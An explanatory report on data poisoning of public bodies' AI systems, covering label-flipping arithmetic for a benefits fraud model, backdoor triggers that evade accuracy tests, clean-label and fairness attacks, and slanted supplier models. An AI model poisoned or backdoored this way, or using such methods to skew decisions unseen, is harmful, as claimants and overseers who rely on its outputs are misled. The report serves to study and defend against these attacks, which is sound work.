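# Poisoned and biased training data in attacks on public bodies' AI systems

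## What is data poisoning, and where do public bodies' AI systems get their data?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from, so that the system gives the answers an attacker wants. The attacker adds false examples, changes true ones or removes some, and the developer then trains the system on the result, usually without noticing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the earliest cases to computer security. In 2006 and 2008, researchers found ways to mislead software that learned to recognise computer worms and spam email.

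Data poisoning matters to public bodies (ministries, agencies, regulators, police forces, courts, councils and public health services) because much of the data behind their AI systems comes from people they do not employ. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that governments increasingly rely on data and models they do not fully control.

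### How a system learns from old cases

A benefits office might want to know which new claims are likely to be fraudulent. It might hold 100,000 claims from past years. Each record contains facts the claimant supplied, such as address, rent, income and date of claim, and a result of "fraudulent" or "legitimate" that a caseworker entered after checking. That result is the label, which is the answer recorded as correct for that claim. The old claims and their labels make up the training data.

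A model is a mathematical function that turns the facts of one claim into an output, here an estimated probability of fraud. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that determine how much each fact counts. During training, a program runs the old claims through the model, compares the estimates with the labels, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the overall error. The finished model may treat a recent change of bank account as suspicious, even though nobody wrote that rule, because old claims with such a change were labelled "fraudulent" more often than the rest. The program can't check whether a label is correct, so wrong labels affect the parameters in the same way as correct ones.

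The office then uses the model on new claims, which have no labels yet. Because fraud changes, the office retrains the model from time to time, adding the newer claims and their outcomes to the training data.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn through the same cycle of guess, comparison and adjustment on a far larger scale. Their first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. No caseworker needs to label the text, because the right answer is the word that came next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. One form, instruction tuning, teaches the model to follow requests. The benefits office might fine-tune a model it has bought on a few thousand of its own letters so that it drafts replies in the house style.

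Retrieval, unlike training, gives a model information without changing its parameters. When a claimant asks the office's chatbot about help with rent, the software looks up the current guidance page and adds it to the model's input along with the question. If the office deletes a bad page, that page no longer influences later answers, but a model that has already learned from a bad training record stays the same after the record is deleted.

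### What counts as poisoning and what does not

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. A bribed caseworker at the benefits office who marks a batch of fraudulent claims "legitimate" is poisoning the data if the aim is to make the next version of the model more likely to classify similar claims as legitimate.

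A claimant who submits a forged payslip to a finished model commits input corruption, which does not affect training. The model works as designed on false facts, and the effect normally ends with that claim. Hershkovitz uses "data poisoning" more widely, to include tampering with the sources from which a system retrieves its answers. The narrower usage suits a public body better because the remedies differ. An office can delete a forged document or a doctored web page in an afternoon, but a poisoned model may need retraining.

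Specialists use the term evasion, rather than poisoning, for tricking a finished model with a specially crafted input. For example, a claimant might change a detail that a caseworker would think trivial but that the model weights heavily. Unlike the forged payslip, which would also deceive a person, this change deceives only the model. A backdoor combines poisoning and evasion, because an attacker plants a behaviour during training and later triggers it with a cue in the input.

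Data theft, unlike poisoning, extracts information from a model. By querying a finished model many times, an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or to reconstruct parts of that data. This can be a serious breach at an office that holds medical and financial details, but it does not change the model's decisions.

Of the problems that resemble poisoning, unintended bias is the hardest to tell apart from it. Suppose that caseworkers spent years checking claimants from one district more closely than others. They would have found more fraud there, the labels would reflect it, and the model would go on sending that district's claims for checks. A poisoner could aim for the same result. The difference is intent, which is seldom visible in the records. Vassilev and colleagues leave inaccuracy and other accidental flaws out of their catalogue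 because they involve no adversary. In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, has raised concerns about the possible effect of machine learning on vulnerable benefit claimants. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published detailed information on its fairness analysis for the first time in July 2025.

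A false statement to a public body can also end up in its training data. If a claimant lies about income and the office believes the lie and pays, the claim enters the data as a "legitimate" example at the next retraining. This is not poisoning in the strict sense, because the claimant wanted money and was not trying to influence the model, but the training data still contain a mislabelled example.

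### Three kinds of system

The benefits office example closely resembles a real system. People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and in 2024/25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official DWP record from December 2025, describes a model that estimates the probability of fraud in each request before DWP pays any money. The model's inputs are characteristics of the claim, and its labels come from the outcomes of past advances. Requests that score above a threshold go to a member of staff, according to the legal magazine Counsel.

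That employee decides whether to pay. The referral shows no score, and DWP mixes in cases from a random control group so staff do not know which ones the model picked. No outside company takes part. The department retrains the model if its performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities between groups. It withholds its account of how it collects, cleans and stores the data under an exemption in freedom of information law, so outsiders cannot judge how well it protects the labels.

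The advances model has limited reach. DWP has put its direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff went on to reject. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) lists one machine learning model in use at the department and four in development or testing. DWP said in a written answer in October 2026 that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The advances model sends a request to someone who decides on a payment, which is an earlier and milder step than a fraud referral. But DWP's use of models is spreading, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), a news report from November, describes a trial in which a model picks existing claims for review and staff make the decisions.

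Assistants built on large language models draw on a much wider range of material. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that tells people how to replace a Social Security card, register to vote or compare Medicare plans. The General Services Administration, which runs many of the US government's shared services, operates it. Scribner (2026) reported in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that the chatbot uses two commercial models, Grok and Gemini, and that its operators advertise it as turning "29,000 websites into one". They promise that every answer comes from official government websites and links to them.

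That promise covers only retrieval. Grok and Gemini had already learned language and a great deal of general knowledge when their suppliers trained them, and what they learned then can still affect which passage they choose and how they word it. Users can also attach their own files. By early 2027 the site is supposed to let people complete forms, applications and renewals, and a wrong answer could then have worse consequences than a wasted trip to an office.

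The operator also influences the answers. On its first day, the America.gov chatbot replied that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential election. A day later it declined to discuss past elections. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an agency report, says it is unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. A new instruction or filter seems far more likely than overnight retraining. But someone who saw only the two answers could not have told whether the settings, the model or its sources had changed.

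Public bodies also use AI to sort and summarise what the public sends in. US agencies generally have to invite comments before they make a rule, and they can receive a great many. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Former officials warned that courts might overturn rules made this way, because the law requires reasoned decisions and usually nobody can explain how such a system reached its conclusion. The same opacity would make it hard for an agency to prove that nobody had tampered with the tool.

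Some sorting tools handle more personal material. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that uses the wording of a Universal Credit claimant's message to a case manager to predict whether it may indicate a risk of harm. Staff use the model to decide which messages to answer first. A corrupted version could leave an urgent message waiting behind routine ones.

The table lists the usual data sources for each kind of system. "Training" means that the material shapes the model, and "use" means that the finished system takes in the material while running. Poisoning in the strict sense can happen only in training.

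| System | Source of data | Stage | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Facts in claims and case files | Training and use | Claimants; staff who enter or correct records |
| Scoring model | Outcomes of past cases (the labels) | Training | Caseworkers; contractors, where they carry out the checks |
| Scoring model | Records from outside, where the body uses them | Training, use or both | Data vendors; banks; other agencies |
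| Assistant | Pretraining text | Training | Anyone who publishes on the open web; the supplier of the base model, who selects from it |
| Assistant | Fine-tuning examples | Training | The supplier; contractors who write or rate answers; staff, if the body does its own fine-tuning |
| Assistant | Pages fetched by retrieval | Use | Web editors and contractors at the bodies that own the pages |
| Assistant | Questions and attachments | Use | Any user |
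| Sorting tool | Training data of the base model, if it has one | Training | The same people as for an assistant |
| Sorting tool | Past submissions and their labels | Training | Members of the public, who wrote them; staff or contractors, who labelled them |
| Sorting tool | New submissions | Use | Anyone entitled to write in, including organised campaigns |

Someone who can add data to a source may control only part of what a model learns from it. A claimant can put a false rent figure in a case file but cannot enter the label, while a caseworker can enter labels for only a limited number of cases. Vassilev and colleagues treat control over labels separately because some poisoning attacks require it and others don't. A stranger cannot edit a federal web page but can publish text elsewhere that a supplier may later collect for pretraining.

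The number of systems affected also differs. False outcomes in one office's files harm that office's model. But many public bodies may build on the same base model, and corruption at the supplier would then affect all of them. Hershkovitz calls this a one-to-many risk. His list of plausible attackers includes states, criminals, commercial competitors and insiders.

### What an attacker might want

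An attacker with money at stake may want only one favourable decision, or a steady run of them, such as paying an advance, granting a licence or leaving a company off an inspection list. The rest of the system can keep working normally, and the attacker would prefer that it did, because a visible fault would prompt an inquiry.

A cruder aim is to make the system malfunction generally. If a fraud model flags thousands of honest claimants, staff waste time checking them, payments arrive late, and the office may have to switch the model off.

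An influence campaign would be more interested in planting a slanted account of events. If an official assistant repeated the campaign's version of a war or an election, that version would carry the government's authority, and the person asking would never see the planted text.

Any of these can reduce public trust, but that can also be the attacker's whole aim. An attacker who publicly proves that some of the training data were false gives every refused claimant a reason to dispute the decision, even those the office was right to refuse.

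## How can a few false records change what a model does?

An office may hold 100,000 past claims, but only a few hundred of them will resemble a given new claim. The model's estimate for that claim depends mostly on those few hundred, so an attacker targeting one kind of claim needs only enough false records to outweigh the real ones of that kind.

### Training and the attacker's problem

Training is a search for the parameters that make the model's average error on the old cases as small as possible:

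$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The number of records is n, x_i stands for the facts in record i, and y_i is its label, with 1 for "fraudulent" and 0 for "legitimate". The parameters are θ, and f(x_i, θ) is the model's estimate for that record. The function ℓ measures how wrong the estimate is, often as the square of the difference between estimate and label. "Arg min" means the value of θ that makes the average of ℓ smallest, and this value, θ*, is the finished model.

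An attacker starts from the behaviour they want and works back to the records that would produce it. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write this as one optimisation wrapped around another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta_p) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

The right-hand part describes the training that the office does anyway. D is the honest data, D_p is the set of false records, and D ∪ D_p is the two together. L is the average error from the first formula, sometimes with an extra term that discourages extreme parameters, and θ_p is the resulting model. In the left-hand part, the attacker looks for the false records that make W as large as possible. W measures how far the model's outputs on D′, the cases the attacker wants to influence, serve the attacker's purpose. The attacker can usually add only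 a limited number of false records.

Finding the most effective set of false records takes a lot of computation, because the model must be retrained to test each candidate set. Simple linear models allow a mathematical shortcut. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) points out that the shortcut's running time grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which rules it out for neural networks with millions of them. However, attackers can often manage without an exact solution, and simply changing labels can be quite effective.

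### Eleven labels in 100,000

Suppose that 200 of the office's 100,000 past claims are of one type and that caseworkers found fraud in 30 of them. If the model can give only one estimate for the whole type, the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of the labels, 30/200 or 15%. The model sends every type with an estimated rate of 10% or more for a check, so it flags this one.

A bribed caseworker now relabels 11 of the 30 fraudulent claims as "legitimate". The average falls to 19/200, or 9.5%, and after the next retraining the model lets every claim of this type through. The caseworker has changed 0.011% of the office's data, but that is 5.5% of the records that determine this estimate.

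Someone who cannot change the labels would need to add 101 invented claims that the office accepts as legitimate to bring the rate just under 10% (30 in 301). They could also delete 12 of the fraudulent records, which would leave 18 in 188, or 9.6%. Researchers have paid little attention to deletion. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that almost all published attacks insert or replace material.

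The number of records an attacker needs to falsify depends on how close the claim type is to the threshold. If 22 of the 200 claims had been fraudulent (11%), the caseworker would have had to change only three labels. If 100 had been fraudulent (50%), the caseworker would have had to change 81.

Overall accuracy is almost no help in detecting the poisoning. Suppose the office tests both versions of the model on 100,000 correctly labelled claims with the same mix, and counts a flag as a prediction of fraud. The unpoisoned model flags all 200 or so claims of this type, so it is right about 30 and wrong about 170. The poisoned model flags none, so it is right about 170 but lets about 30 frauds go unchecked. Measured accuracy rises by 0.14 percentage points, and a manager who watched only that figure would see a small improvement. The average squared error worsens, but only by about 0.000006.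 The Department for Work and Pensions retrains its advances model when performance drops significantly, and a change this small would not count as a significant drop.

The example assumes that the model estimates each type's rate only from that type's records, as in a table of averages. Real models share parameters between types, so the other 99,800 records also influence the estimate. They may move it back towards the value it would have without the false labels, or the false labels may also distort the estimates for similar types. A more flexible model can fit a small group of records more closely, so it behaves more like the table.

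### What different attacks require

All the main types of poisoning fit the attacker's formula. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), groups five entries from the American catalogue under data poisoning because it sorts attacks by technique rather than aim. The attacker's aim matters a good deal to a public body, since it determines what the attacker must control and whether anyone is likely to notice.

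An attack on the whole model, called an availability attack, tries to make the system useless. Here D′ is every case the office will see. The crudest method is to mislabel records, but correct records soon outweigh scattered errors, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that the attacker may need to control a large percentage of the data. Carefully calculated records each do more damage, though the attacker may need to know the model and its training data to calculate them. The 2008 attack on spam filters used spam containing long runs of words common in legitimate email, and a filter that learned from it began to block genuine messages. The attacker measures success by the rise in error over all test cases, which an office can also see if it tracks its model's accuracy.

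At the other extreme, D′ may contain a single case, such as next month's licence application from a particular company. The attack succeeds if that case gets the wrong output and the outputs for other cases don't change. The attacker has to know in advance roughly what the case will look like. Someone who controls labels can insert several similar records with the wrong answer, and the model will learn that answer. The task is harder without control of labels. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives a figure of around 50 poisoned examples for one target when the victim trains a neural network from scratch. Müller and colleagues cite an experiment in which one example was enough, but the victim was adapting an existing network. Nearly all the experiments without label control used images, so they provide little evidence about tables of claims.

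An attack on a subgroup, such as all applicants in one trade, falls between these extremes. The relabelled benefit claims are an example. According to *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023), most research has focused on the two extremes, even though the subgroup is the more realistic target. The attacker needs to add or alter records that resemble the subgroup, but does not need to know the exact cases that will arrive later. The attack succeeds if the error rate rises a lot inside the subgroup and only a little outside it.

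In a 2020 study, Jagielski and colleagues tested the effect of false records on a small neural network that predicts from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They used a public dataset of 48,843 people. The attacker could not see the victim's training data but had a separate sample of the same kind. The attacker sorted this sample into 100 clusters of similar people and added wrongly labelled records from one cluster to the victim's data. When the false records equalled the cluster's genuine ones in number, accuracy fell by an average of 34 percentage points in the five worst-hit clusters, which had only about 45 records each, and by about 1.4 points outside the target clusters.

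The 34-point figure covers the five most fragile clusters out of a hundred, so a typical cluster would suffer less. An attacker targeting a particular group may also do less damage. When the researchers defined the subgroups by recorded traits such as education, the damage to the worst five averaged 21 points. *Fragile Giants* (2024) also describes subgroups that mean something to people as harder to poison than clusters chosen by computer, but closer to what a real attacker would want.

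Larger models did not resist the attack better. On a set of photographs, the same method lowered accuracy on the five worst-affected clusters by 33 points in a small network and 62 in a much larger one. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more specific rules for each subgroup, which would make them behave more like the table of averages in the benefits example. They also proved a limit for models that decide separately for each subgroup. If n records fall into k such groups, some attack with at most n/k false records will change the model more often than not. The smallest group holds at most n/k records, so that many false records with opposite labels can match it. With 100,000 claims of 500 types, an attacker would need at most 200 false records. Real models are harder to change this way, and no subgroup in the experiments fell to zero accuracy even when false records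 outnumbered honest ones two to one.

To use a backdoor, an attacker must control both the training data and the later input. The attacker adds a cue, called the trigger, to some training records that carry the desired label, and later to the inputs that the model should give that label. In the first such attack on modern image classifiers, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels. The model then put any picture with the patch into the class the researchers had chosen. Other researchers have used ordinary objects, such as sunglasses and earrings, as triggers for face recognition.

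Unlike the bribed caseworker in the relabelling example, whose false records had to outweigh honest ones, a backdoor attacker can choose a cue that honest records do not contain. No honest record then contradicts the planted pattern, and the model reduces its average error by learning it. The attacker still needs enough false records for the cue to override everything else in the case. In 2020 Jagielski and colleagues gave 10% or 20% of the training data as examples of what earlier backdoor attacks needed, but later experiments on large language models have used far less.

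Researchers judge a backdoor mainly by its attack success rate, the share of test cases containing the trigger in which the model does what the attacker intended. They also compare the model's performance on ordinary cases with that of an unpoisoned model, because a visible difference would reveal the attack. Fendley and colleagues list further measures, including how much data the attacker must change and whether the behaviour persists after later training on clean data.

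In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that a person would accept as correct. This suits an attacker who can supply examples but can't control their labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared security service and antivirus tools decide whether it is harmful. With images, the attacker alters a picture slightly so that people still see what the label describes, but the model picks up features of the intended target and learns to give the target that label. A clean-label attack can aim at the whole model, a single case or a backdoor that a trigger activates, and its success is measured according to that aim. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that use false labels.

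The 101 added benefit claims could all be genuine. If accomplices filed honest claims of the right type, caseworkers would check them and correctly mark them "legitimate", and the rate would still fall below the threshold. An auditor who rechecked every file would find no error, although the sudden rise in claims of that type might attract attention.

### The warfarin experiment

The classic experiment on tabular data is a 2018 study by Jagielski and colleagues. Earlier researchers had attacked systems that sort cases into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Jagielski and colleagues attacked linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each fact by a weight and adding up the results. They used three public datasets, on house prices, loan interest rates and warfarin doses.

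Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow safe range, because too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots. The researchers drew 1,400 records from a dataset of 5,700 patients, which covered personal details, genetic variants that affect the drug, and other medicines. They used a third of the records to train the model, a third to test it and a third for validation, and averaged the results over five runs. They tried four versions of linear regression, which differ in how they discourage large weights, with poison rates from 4% to 20%.

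The main attack began by copying real records and giving the copies wrong doses. It then adjusted the facts and the dose in each false record step by step, in whichever direction increased the model's error, and retrained the model as it went. Squared error makes this effective because an error twice as large counts four times as much, so a false record far from the true pattern has a large effect on the model's weights.

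At a poison rate of 20%, the attack on one common version, known as LASSO, changed the recommended dose by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. The median dose before the attack was 30 milligrams a week, so an increase of 139% would bring it to about 72. At a poison rate of 8%, the dose still changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

These figures are for an attacker in a very strong position. One record in five is a large share, and in the main version of the attack the attacker knew the training data, the method and even the trained parameters. The attack also aimed to do as much damage as possible across all patients, and a doctor would probably question a dose more than double the usual one. The attacker's knowledge mattered less than might be expected. When the researchers built the false warfarin records from a substitute dataset, the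 errors were as large as in the original attack or somewhat larger. Every attack did less harm on the loan data, which a straight-line model fitted badly to begin with.

Müller and colleagues returned to the warfarin data two years later with a much weaker attacker, who knew nothing about the model and had only a smaller sample of similar data. At a poison rate of 2%, the typical error in the dose rose by 29%, and the number of patients whose recommended dose came within 20% of the correct one fell by 21%. The dataset's 59 contributors each supplied 1.7% of it on average, so one dishonest contributor with an average share could have done nearly as much damage. Across 26 datasets, a poison rate of 4% doubled the squared error of most of the models tested.

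The later study also found large differences between models. Huber regression, a long-established method that gives less weight to extreme errors, was barely affected by the 2% warfarin attack, with its average error rising only from 8.40 to 8.46. Removing the worst-fitting records undid the damage to most of the other models. The 2020 results are better evidence than the 2018 results of what a single insider could achieve. They also show that the damage depends on the method used, which a public body can choose for itself.

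### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

In an ordinary test, developers hold back some of the old cases, run the finished model on them and count how often its output matches the label. This can reveal an attack on the whole model, because the damage appears in every part of the test. It can also reveal an attack on a subgroup if someone checks that subgroup's results separately. It normally misses a backdoor, which affects only cases that contain the trigger, because the held-back cases normally contain none.

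In a 2020 paper, Jagielski and colleagues formally describe a successful backdoor as one that leaves accuracy unchanged on the natural data but ruins it on the same data with the trigger added. An accuracy test samples the natural data, so a model can get a perfect score and still fail completely when the trigger is present. If the trigger appears by chance in one claim in a million, a test on 10,000 claims has a 99% chance of containing no example. If one did appear, it would produce a single wrong answer in 10,000, which would look like ordinary error.

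There are too many possible triggers for testers to find the right one by guessing. On a form with only 30 yes-or-no boxes, there are more than 4.5 million ways to choose five boxes and answer them. Free text and photographs allow far more.

The test data may also contain poison. Developers often split one collection of records at random into a training part and a test part, and Müller and colleagues point out that a defender has to assume any such split contains false records. A triggered record in the test part would carry the attacker's label, so when the backdoored model gave that label as its answer, the test would count it as correct.

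One of their experiments helps to explain how a model can have both kinds of behaviour at once. They attacked a neural network with the simpler of the two methods from the 2018 study, which places false records in extreme regions where real cases seldom occur. Even at a poison rate of 10%, the network's error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. A straight line has to shift towards the false records and away from the true ones, but a flexible model can fit both. That flexibility protected the network's overall accuracy in this experiment, and it also allows a model with a backdoor to behave normally the rest of the time.

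Looking inside the model is not enough to identify a backdoor either. Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A fraud model may have learned from honest records that a recent change of bank account is suspicious, and learned in the same way from planted records that some odd combination of entries is safe. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know something about how the attacker works or where the records came from.

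## How does biased data serve an attacker?

A system is biased if it systematically treats groups of people differently in ways that the facts of their cases do not justify. Public bodies' records often contain bias already, as in the earlier example of the closely checked district. An attacker can plant the same kind of bias by altering records, which counts as data poisoning, or can leave the data alone and exploit a bias the model already has, which does not.

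### Bias without an attacker, and attackers without poison

Rotterdam's welfare model is a well-documented case of unplanned bias. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city used it to rank people on welfare by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and officials investigated people with high scores. The model had learned from about 12,700 earlier investigations, with 315 facts about each person. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and reported in 2023 that being a woman, being a parent or speaking little Dutch raised a person's score. The city itself, not an attacker, chose which facts to include and whom to investigate, and the model learned from the results.

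A fraudster can profit from biased training data without having tampered with it. Suppose a benefits office's model, trained on such data, flags 10% of claims from one district and 2% from another, although fraud is equally common in both. A gang that files 100 false claims can expect about ten to be flagged if it uses addresses in the first district and about two if it uses addresses in the second, provided the claims otherwise resemble others from the same district. The gang could learn of the difference from an insider or a few trial claims. It might also find it in the office's fairness figures, if those are detailed enough.

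Experts at a London exercise in 2019 rated the exploitation of bias as a low threat, but the bias can grow without the gang doing anything more. The office pays the unchecked claims and records them as "legitimate", so the favoured district looks even safer to the model after the next retraining.

### Planting a gap between two groups

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) suggests two reasons for planting bias. Some attackers would profit from the skewed decisions, for example on loans. Others might want a government agency's model to look unfair, so that the public stops trusting it.

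A common measure of bias is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B)\,\right|$$

Ŷ is the model's decision, where 1 means favourable, and P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the share of group A that gets a favourable decision. Groups may differ in ways that matter to the decision, so a gap between their shares does not prove unfairness.

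A training set might contain 2,000 past permit applications, 1,000 each from groups A and B, with 600 approvals in each group. If a corrupt official changes 50 of group B's approvals to refusals, only 2.5% of the records are altered, but group B's approval rate falls from 60% to 55%, 5 percentage points below group A's. A model that can tell the groups apart and reproduces each group's rate will show the same gap on new applications. Deleting the column that names the group may not prevent this, because a postcode or first language can stand in for it.

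A more careful official would change 25 approvals to refusals in group B and 25 refusals to approvals in group A. The approval rate becomes 57.5% in group B and 62.5% in group A. This produces the same gap by changing the same number of records, but the overall approval rate stays at 60%, which hides the change. Someone who can add records but not change them would need to add 91 invented refusals to group B to produce that gap, since 600 approvals in 1,091 records is about 55%.

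*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) uses a ratio instead of a difference, taken from the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under that rule, the less favoured group's rate should be at least 80% of the other's. After the first official's changes the ratio is 55/60, or 92%, so the altered records would pass. To push the ratio below 80%, the official would have to change more than 120 approvals, or 6% of all the records. An attacker who wants to cause a scandal therefore has to change more records than one who wants an advantage that goes unnoticed.

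### What the fairness experiments found

Solans and colleagues appear to have published the first poisoning attack aimed at fairness. They wanted the model to refuse everyone in the disadvantaged group and approve everyone in the advantaged one, so they gave a set of clean records the opposite labels. They then adjusted false training records step by step, much as in the warfarin attack, to make the model's predictions differ from those labels.

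Researchers tested the attack on 2,000 artificial records and on data about 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, where the label records whether police rearrested the person within two years. With artificial data, the gap between groups widened in every setting, and most where the groups already differed a lot. On the Florida data, an attacker who knew the model and its training data could keep adding false records with steady effect and a modest loss of accuracy. An attacker who had only similar data was effective until false records reached about 20%, after which the results became erratic and accuracy sometimes fell far enough to reveal the attack. An ordinary attack on accuracy had much less effect on fairness.

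Mehrabi and colleagues added two more methods. Their anchoring attack places false records right beside real ones, with the same group and nearly the same facts but the opposite label. Refused applicants from the advantaged group acquire approved lookalikes, and approved applicants from the disadvantaged group acquire refused ones. Their influence attack adjusts false records to maximise a sum:

$$L_{adv} = \ell_{acc} + \lambda\,\ell_{fairness}$$

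Here ℓ_acc is the model's ordinary error and ℓ_fairness measures how closely its scores follow group membership. The attacker chooses λ, and a higher value directs the attack more toward unfairness and less toward causing errors. In tests on the Florida records, German credit records and a survey of drug use, with gender as the group, the influence attack damaged fairness the most.

Other researchers had mixed success in repeating this work. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce the results from the paper alone and struggled even with the original code. After rebuilding parts of the code and making many assumptions, they supported three of the five main claims. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues confirmed that both attacks affect fairness, and found that reversing the sign of λ makes the influence attack reduce bias. The title of the study by Kirca, Hamerslag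 and colleagues (2022) includes the mark that the journal ReScience C uses for failed replications.

Chan and Tong give the clearest numbers in *Adversarial Bias* (2025), which retests the anchoring attacks alongside a new one. The new attack repeatedly trains a stand-in model, finds people whose predicted outcome does not yet match their group, and adds copies of their records with the label the attacker wants. For each attack, they prepared 100 sets of false records and kept the one that scored best on a chosen measure. The table shows results for the Florida data when the attacker adds one false record for every real one. Logistic regression is a simple weighted formula, and a decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions.

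| Attack | Model | Change in gap (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random anchoring, chosen for accuracy | Logistic regression | +15.5 | −0.3 |
| Random anchoring, chosen for accuracy | Decision tree | −7.2 | −1.3 |
| Random anchoring, chosen for unfairness | Logistic regression | +60.8 | −13.4 |
| Random anchoring, chosen for unfairness | Decision tree | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Chan and Tong's attack | Logistic regression | +76.8 | −28.1 |
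| Chan and Tong's attack | Decision tree | +77.5 | −30.6 |

The top row should worry a public body most, because the gap widened by 15.5 points while accuracy hardly changed. But the attacker supplied half of the training data, and the same attack slightly narrowed the gap on the German credit records. Anchoring also failed against decision trees trained on the Florida data. Solans and colleagues had similarly found their own attack weaker on decision trees.

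At this poison rate, accuracy fell by between 18 and 42 points in eleven of the twelve combinations of three datasets and four model types that Chan and Tong tested. An office would notice a fall of that size, so the results appear to contradict their description of the method as stealthy and able to maintain overall performance.

Some developers train models under a fairness constraint, which limits the gap in how a model treats different groups. *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (2022) derives upper and lower bounds on how much data an attacker must corrupt to defeat such a constraint. The two bounds are equal when the attacker wants the model that training would have produced without the constraint. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a hidden version of the attack, in which a backdoor makes a model much less fair when its trigger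 is present, without reducing overall accuracy.

### Police forces that corrupted their own records

Insiders have also falsified public records on a large scale for reasons unrelated to AI. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified 13 US jurisdictions where police had a documented history of unlawful or biased practice and an interest in predictive policing, software that forecasts crime to help direct patrols. The study covers practices that can distort police data, including falsified reports, planted evidence, unconstitutional searches and "juked stats", the manipulation of crime figures to make crime appear to fall.

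In Chicago, data from a period of misconduct went directly into the city's predictive system. The researchers found a high risk of the same thing in New Orleans. Maricopa County, Arizona, had published too little information for them to judge.

These practices distort forecasts in opposite directions. An officer who records a robbery as a lesser offence makes the street look safer than it is, while planted evidence and unlawful searches make a neighbourhood look more criminal. The officers wanted better figures or more arrests, and few were probably thinking about a model, so their conduct falls outside the strict definition of poisoning.

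Retraining may not correct the error. For example, two districts could have equal crime even though past misconduct has left 60% of recorded offences in one and 40% in the other. If the force divides its patrols in that proportion, and officers record offences in proportion to the time they spend in each district, next year's records will again split 60 to 40 and seem to confirm the forecast. The effect should be stronger for drug offences than for burglary, because records of crimes that victims report depend less on patrols. Richardson and colleagues documented where tainted records and predictive systems overlapped, but did not measure how far the forecasts changed.

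### Why intent is hard to prove

An investigator who finds a gap between two groups' approval rates first has to consider chance. If a model approved both groups at the same underlying rate, two samples of 1,000 decisions would still differ by 5 percentage points or more about one time in 40. Testing more cases can rule out chance, but it can't show whether an official was corrupt, prejudiced or careless, because all three kinds of official leave wrongly refused applications in the files. Solans and colleagues note that their method can also model the harm from mislabelled data that nobody intended to corrupt.

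Proof of intent usually has to come from outside the training data. It could be a payment to the official or a run of changes from one login shortly before retraining. A refused applicant may not need such proof, since British law on indirect discrimination covers practices that put a group at an unjustified disadvantage, regardless of intent. The office has more reason to seek it, because someone who altered one batch of records on purpose will probably alter the next, and correcting the first batch would not stop them.

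### Slant that comes with a supplier's model

A public body that buys a language model seldom sees the training data, so it has to judge the supplier by the model's answers. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST (2025) reported that they echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US reference models did. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this result came from politically sensitive questions, and the evaluation compared DeepSeek with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic.

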